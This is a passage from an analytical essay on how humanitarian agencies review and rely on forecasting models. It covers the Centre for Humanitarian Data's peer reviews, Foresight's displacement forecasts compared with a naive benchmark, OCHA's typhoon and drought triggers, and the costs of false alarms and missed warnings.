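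This evidence is limited. Three people answered the pilot's first survey and four answered the second. Only half of those in the second survey thought their documentation helped them consider fairness and bias they would otherwise have missed. Much of the remaining evidence came from exercises in which staff imagined how clients and reviewers felt, although reviewers did confirm in separate surveys that they could not see what effect they themselves had. The summary also describes the organisation as a startup preparing to launch a product, presumably in a passage left over from another pilot. Still, the Centre's staff had little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own procedure.

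One of those weaknesses is that the 2019 draft gave the client the final say on whether to publish some or all of the results. Clients seem to have kept that choice after the 2021 update, since the January 2023 summary of the pilot still describes moderators as hoping that a client is "willing to make the review public". The published reports may therefore be more favourable than the full set. Poole recommended an open archive of review results in 2019, and staff again suggested a public archive of past reviews during the pilot.

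Canada's federal government has a stricter rule for its own automated systems. According to its *Guide on peer review*, any project at the second impact level or higher needs a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. The Centre can't impose such a rule on UNHCR or the Red Cross, but OCHA could adopt one for triggers in its own frameworks.

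Even mandatory review would come late for people who want a say in the design. The CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework*, newer guidance for humanitarian organisations, requires community participation at every stage. It also tells agencies to secure audit rights before they deploy a system, because choices made during purchase and design determine what anyone can later inspect or contest.

### Later reviews and what came of them

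The Centre for Humanitarian Data continued after the pilot, posting five model reports in July 2023 on the triggers in Bangladesh, Chad and Nepal, the INFORM Risk Index and a model for monitoring displacement worldwide. Its latest seems to be the *Model Report* (2024) on CAST, a conflict forecasting system from the data organisation ACLED.

CAMRI's *Doug Specht undertakes ethical review for UN report on INFORM Risk Index* recounts Specht's warning that people outside the aid system could use the index to stigmatise whole populations. Specht also raised the treatment of missing data, including gaps linked to international sanctions.

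The Centre has also applied the Framework to a tool for scoring people. In March 2022 it published a *Model Report* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2022) on Cider, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that infers poverty from mobile phone data. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2023) lists WFP and the World Bank as users, based on information from the developers. An expert review of Cider can help an agency decide whether to adopt it, but a family that loses aid because of its phone records would still need an explanation and a way to appeal.

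There is little evidence that clients follow the recommendations. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* reports that the developers were refining Foresight in response to the review. OCHA's *Model Report* (2022) on the Philippine typhoon model reports that the ethical reviewer wanted a plan for storms that the model missed. The extra trigger for super typhoons in OCHA's 2025 framework fits this recommendation, though the review may not have prompted it. The Burkina Faso report contains no reply from OCHA to its reviewers.

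## Misplaced trust in forecasts

People can trust even a fully documented model too much. Critics object that decision-makers rely on forecasts more than the tested record warrants, and that they treat whatever a model forecasts as if it were human need. A typhoon model estimates damaged houses and a conflict model may estimate battle deaths, but neither figure shows how many people lack food or medicine.

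Defenders reply that forecasts should be compared with what agencies do without them, which is to wait for the disaster or plan on their staff's judgement. That judgement has a poor record. Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, checked 140 humanitarian response plans, which the agencies in a country draw up together each year. About 70 percent of the plans underestimated the number of displaced people, and the average error was 22 percent. Three weeks before the Rohingya began fleeing to Bangladesh in August 2017, UNHCR ranked its operation there at medium risk of an emergency. It had little emergency stock and had to bring in supplies and specialists after people started arriving.

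Kjærum and Madsen work for the Danish Refugee Council, which builds forecasting models, but they take the Rohingya case from UNHCR's own evaluation. The Centre's reply is good but incomplete. Acting on a fairly inaccurate forecast can still be better than sending aid late or relying on a poor guess. But the forecast should also beat any cheaper one, and its users need to know where it fails.

### Foresight and the naive benchmark

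The Danish Refugee Council and IBM built Foresight to estimate the total number of people displaced from a country one to three years ahead. It is trained on national figures since 1995, using 148 indicators of the economy, violence, governance, the environment and society. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Like most such models, Foresight depends on past relationships continuing to hold.

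The developers set out their tests in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020). They compared Foresight with the naive benchmark, the simple forecast that next year will be like last year. This is hard to beat, because most displaced people remain displaced from one year to the next. The developers trained the model on data up to 2009 and had it forecast 2010, then added a year and repeated the exercise. For each forecast, they divided the gap between the forecast and the true figure by the true figure, then averaged the results. Lower percentages are better:

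| Country | Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Foresight | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan | Naive benchmark | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Myanmar | Foresight | 8.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Myanmar | Naive benchmark | 15.1% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

For Afghanistan, Foresight was almost no more accurate than the naive benchmark, and at two years it was less accurate. For Myanmar, it nearly halved the benchmark's error at one year, but by the third year its advantage was only about two percentage points.

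These tests covered 2010 to 2015. When the developers extended them to 2019, the model's one-year error was 8 percent for Afghanistan and 10 percent for Myanmar, compared with 11.2 and 15.4 percent for the naive benchmark. These results are better evidence for the model, but ten yearly forecasts per country is still a small sample. The developers also had no workable way to test the uncertainty range they published with each forecast.

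### What an average error hides

Suppose the number of displaced people in a country stays at 4 million for nine years and jumps to 5 million in the tenth. The naive forecast is exactly right nine times and 20 percent too low once, so its mean error is only 2 percent, even though it missed the only year in which agencies needed a warning. A model that was 3 percent off in every flat year but forecast 4.8 million for the tenth would have a higher mean error, 3.1 percent, but would be far more useful.

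Foresight has the same weakness. Foresight's builders report in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) that it would have missed the Rohingya crisis of 2017, when close to a million people fled Myanmar. The average error for Myanmar was only 10 percent over the longer test period, which includes 2017.

The technical reviewers came from UNHCR's innovation team, which had built Project Jetson. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020), they found that Foresight was suitable for national planning but not for targeting aid or making decisions in real time, and that it did not capture sudden displacement. They advised the developers to compare it with a simple linear model to show what the extra complexity gained. They also wanted the scoring to reflect how decision-makers weigh misses against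 false alarms, and wanted users to have guidance on what to do when a projection proves wrong. The developers had written little about errors in their model card, beyond noting that errors could leave agencies over- or under-prepared and that nobody should act on the model alone.

This review answers the criticism well because it gives decision-makers specific reasons not to rely on Foresight for certain purposes, though they may ignore those reasons.

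### Foresight's later record

Across 214 Foresight forecasts for 26 countries, Kjærum and Madsen report a mean error of 19 percent and a median of 11 percent. The gap implies that some very large errors pull up the mean. For the 123 forecasts that could be compared with a figure in a response plan, Foresight had a mean error of 19 percent and a median of 12 percent, while the plans had 23 and 17 percent.

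This is the most relevant comparison with human judgement, and it modestly favours the model. But Kjærum and Madsen do not give the naive benchmark's error for the same 123 cases. Planners might have done as well as the model by copying last year's figure, in which case little of its advantage would come from machine learning.

Public descriptions of Foresight have been more favorable. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2023* (2023) claims "a high degree of accuracy", but discloses that only 100 of the 214 forecasts came within 10 percent of the true figure and that the model has difficulty predicting surges. DevelopmentAid wrote in its coverage of the 2025 forecast that Foresight "accurately predicts displacement trends".

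The 2023 edition, published that March, listed Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique and Myanmar as the countries where displacement would grow most that year. It did not list Sudan, where war broke out in April and uprooted 12.6 million people within two years, according to Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025). A model built on yearly national statistics could hardly have predicted this, but an agency that had used the list to decide where to cut staff would have been poorly prepared to respond.

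The forecast for 2025, by contrast, was too high. The Danish Refugee Council expected a "staggering spike" of 4.2 million in the number of displaced people that year, from 122.6 million, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Forcibly displaced to surge by 6.7 mln in 2025-2026*. Instead, the world total fell to 117.8 million, according to *117.8 million people displaced* (Egeland, 2026), a statement by the head of the Norwegian Refugee Council. Nearly 4.4 million refugees and more than 10 million internally displaced people went home during the year, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026).

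Adding the forecast rise to the starting figure gives 126.8 million displaced people, about 8 percent above the outcome. The forecast would count as accurate because it was within 10 percent, even though it predicted a rise and the number fell. A naive forecast of no change would have been about 4 percent off. This calculation is rough because Foresight covers only 27 countries, which have 93 percent of displaced people.

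Displacement can fall even when need does not. The IDMC monitors displacement within countries. Its *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) attributes the decline largely to returns in parts of Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Syria, and warns that going home does not always solve people's problems. Egeland's statement includes a photograph of Maria, who returned to her home in eastern Congo to find it empty and the roof stolen. People like her may no longer be counted as displaced but still need as much help as before.

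In its latest forecast, from April 2026, the Danish Refugee Council expects another 4.2 million people to be displaced by the end of 2027. Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026) reports that this figure leaves out everyone fleeing the current war in the Middle East, because the data stop at the end of 2025. The Council was open about the omission, but anyone who relied on the headline figure for planning would have left out a war that was already under way. Lebanon, where Israeli strikes had driven people from the south, is not among the 26 countries listed for the Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026).

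### Late typhoon warnings and weak drought forecasts

Peer reviews of two of OCHA's triggers found serious problems with weather forecasts, even though these are based on physics and frequent measurement.

OCHA's report on the Philippine typhoon model records that the model did not predict an extreme event from Typhoon Goni in 2020 until a few hours before landfall. For Typhoon Phanfone in 2019, the forecast reached the trigger only 12 hours ahead, too late to plan any aid. The model takes several hours to run, so the storm data may be out of date by the time it finishes. It also performs poorly at very low and very high levels of damage. The poor performance at very high levels is more worrying because early aid matters most in the worst storms. The technical reviewer asked the developers to specify how much over- or underestimation was acceptable in the field.

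Niger's drought trigger can release money up to six months before the rainy season, based on seasonal forecasts. OCHA reports that the technical reviewer found only a weak correlation between these forecasts and observed rainfall in the Maradi and Niamey regions, and a low or even negative correlation in the north. A negative correlation means that forecasts of dry weather tended to come before wetter seasons, so acting on them could be worse than choosing years at random.

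Even a perfect rainfall forecast would not be enough to predict hunger. The reviewer pointed out that harvests also depend on temperature and on groundwater for irrigation, and that the model might miss local shortages of rain. OCHA's design includes a safeguard, a second trigger based on measured rainfall, which can release money until one month into the season. This should reduce the number of missed droughts, but it leaves less lead time than a forecast.

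### Forecasting conflict

OCHA's leaders also asked whether triggers could work for war. Caldwell's 2022 study for the Centre for Humanitarian Data found "insufficient justification for exclusively relying on conflict prediction models" to drive anticipatory action. Much of these models' apparent skill comes from predicting that existing wars will continue, and they are far worse at predicting new ones.

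Caldwell cites a comparison between a complex model from the Water, Peace and Security partnership and a simple one based only on ongoing conflict. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with conflict counted as one and peace as zero. Lower scores are better, and the simple model scored 0.057 while the complex one scored 0.084. Caldwell concludes that, until complex models clearly do better, sending aid where there is already fighting would reach more of the people whom future conflict will affect.

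The study also supports the objection about need. Some models count a country as in conflict after 25 deaths in a month or as few as ten in a year. An agency can't work out from such a forecast how many people will need food or shelter, or where.

Henningsen (2025), of UNHCR, writes in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* that models can now forecast conflict with high accuracy, but that it is often unclear which events will make large numbers of people leave. Caldwell's findings on accuracy may therefore be out of date, but it is still hard to predict how violence will affect people. The Centre had an obvious interest in extending its triggers to conflict, so it deserves credit for publishing a study that advised against doing so yet.

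### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, so agencies have to decide which kind of error they prefer. Niger's ethical reviewer tolerated false alarms more readily than misses, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose early action costs $5 million and prevents $15 million of losses if a drought comes, but achieves nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of drought, early action saves money on average when 15p is greater than 5, so an agency should act when p is above one third.

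If the agency instead chooses no-regrets activities, such as repairing wells, that are worth $3 million even in a normal year, the condition becomes 15p + 3(1 − p) > 5, and the threshold falls to one sixth. A false alarm then wastes $2 million, while a miss forgoes a net benefit of $10 million, so the agency at least breaks even with up to five false alarms for every drought it acts on.

That assumes the money would otherwise do only $5 million of good. If it could do $9 million of good in another crisis, the condition becomes 15p + 3(1 − p) > 9, and the agency should act only when p is above one half. A false alarm and a miss then each lose $6 million of good. This version is closer to the choice CERF faces, because CERF also pays for emergencies that have already begun. That is why the Burkina Faso reviewer asked what $15 million could achieve elsewhere. The term "no-regrets" is too generous,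 because an agency may well regret spending money on something useful when people elsewhere needed it more.

These thresholds depend on accurate probabilities. If forecasters give a 40 percent chance of drought but drought follows only 10 percent of the time, the agency will lose by acting, even under the most lenient threshold.

Kjærum and Madsen give error rates for AHEAD, another Danish Refugee Council model, which forecasts displacement in small areas three to four months ahead. In tests on past data, a trigger set at 1,200 newly displaced people would have led to the right decision 69 percent of the time, with 17 percent misses and 14 percent false alarms. A trigger set at 10,000 would have led to the right decision 90 percent of the time, and agencies would have acted in only 12 percent of cases.

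The higher figure sounds much better, but large surges are rare, so doing nothing is usually right. An agency that never acted would have been right between 78 and 98 percent of the time, depending on how the remaining errors divide between misses and false alarms. Donors who see only "90 percent correct" can't tell whether the trigger is useful.

### AI forecasts of food crises

In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) accept that AI already improves data collection and forecasting, but want agencies to use it selectively and alongside experts. Anderson says that funding cuts have put early warning systems under "tremendous pressure" to save money with AI, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*. The commentary warns that models can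 miss new kinds of threat and fail to detect manipulated data, a particular danger in wars, where armed groups may alter information on purpose. Anderson and colleagues want independent auditors to accredit models and an analyst to review every forecast before its release, according to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*.

*AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes an example from FEWS NET, the famine early warning network. Its analysts tried to count livestock in East Africa with satellite images and trained models. The satellites passed over at noon, when cattle shelter from the sun under trees, so the images showed no cattle. Someone who knew the region could explain the result, but an automatic system might have reported that the herds had collapsed.

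Two FEWS NET staff co-wrote the commentary, and FEWS NET has an interest in arguing that AI can't replace it. The cattle example shows a fault in one set of images, which better timing might fix. The shortage of data is a more lasting problem. *When crises disappear from view* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that funding cuts have reduced survey coverage in countries such as Somalia and Nigeria, and argues that modelling and satellites can't replace regular information from households. Forecasters also need that information to check whether their forecasts were right.

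Expert forecasts need the same checks. HeiGIT, a geographic research institute in Heidelberg, describes a 2026 comparison of food insecurity assessments for Somalia by FEWS NET and the IPC, the international system for classifying hunger. Between 2017 and 2025, their assessments of current conditions agreed closely, but their projections differed notably, even though both use the same scale. Having an analyst approve each forecast is a sensible precaution, but agencies also need to record analysts' errors to know how far to trust their judgment.
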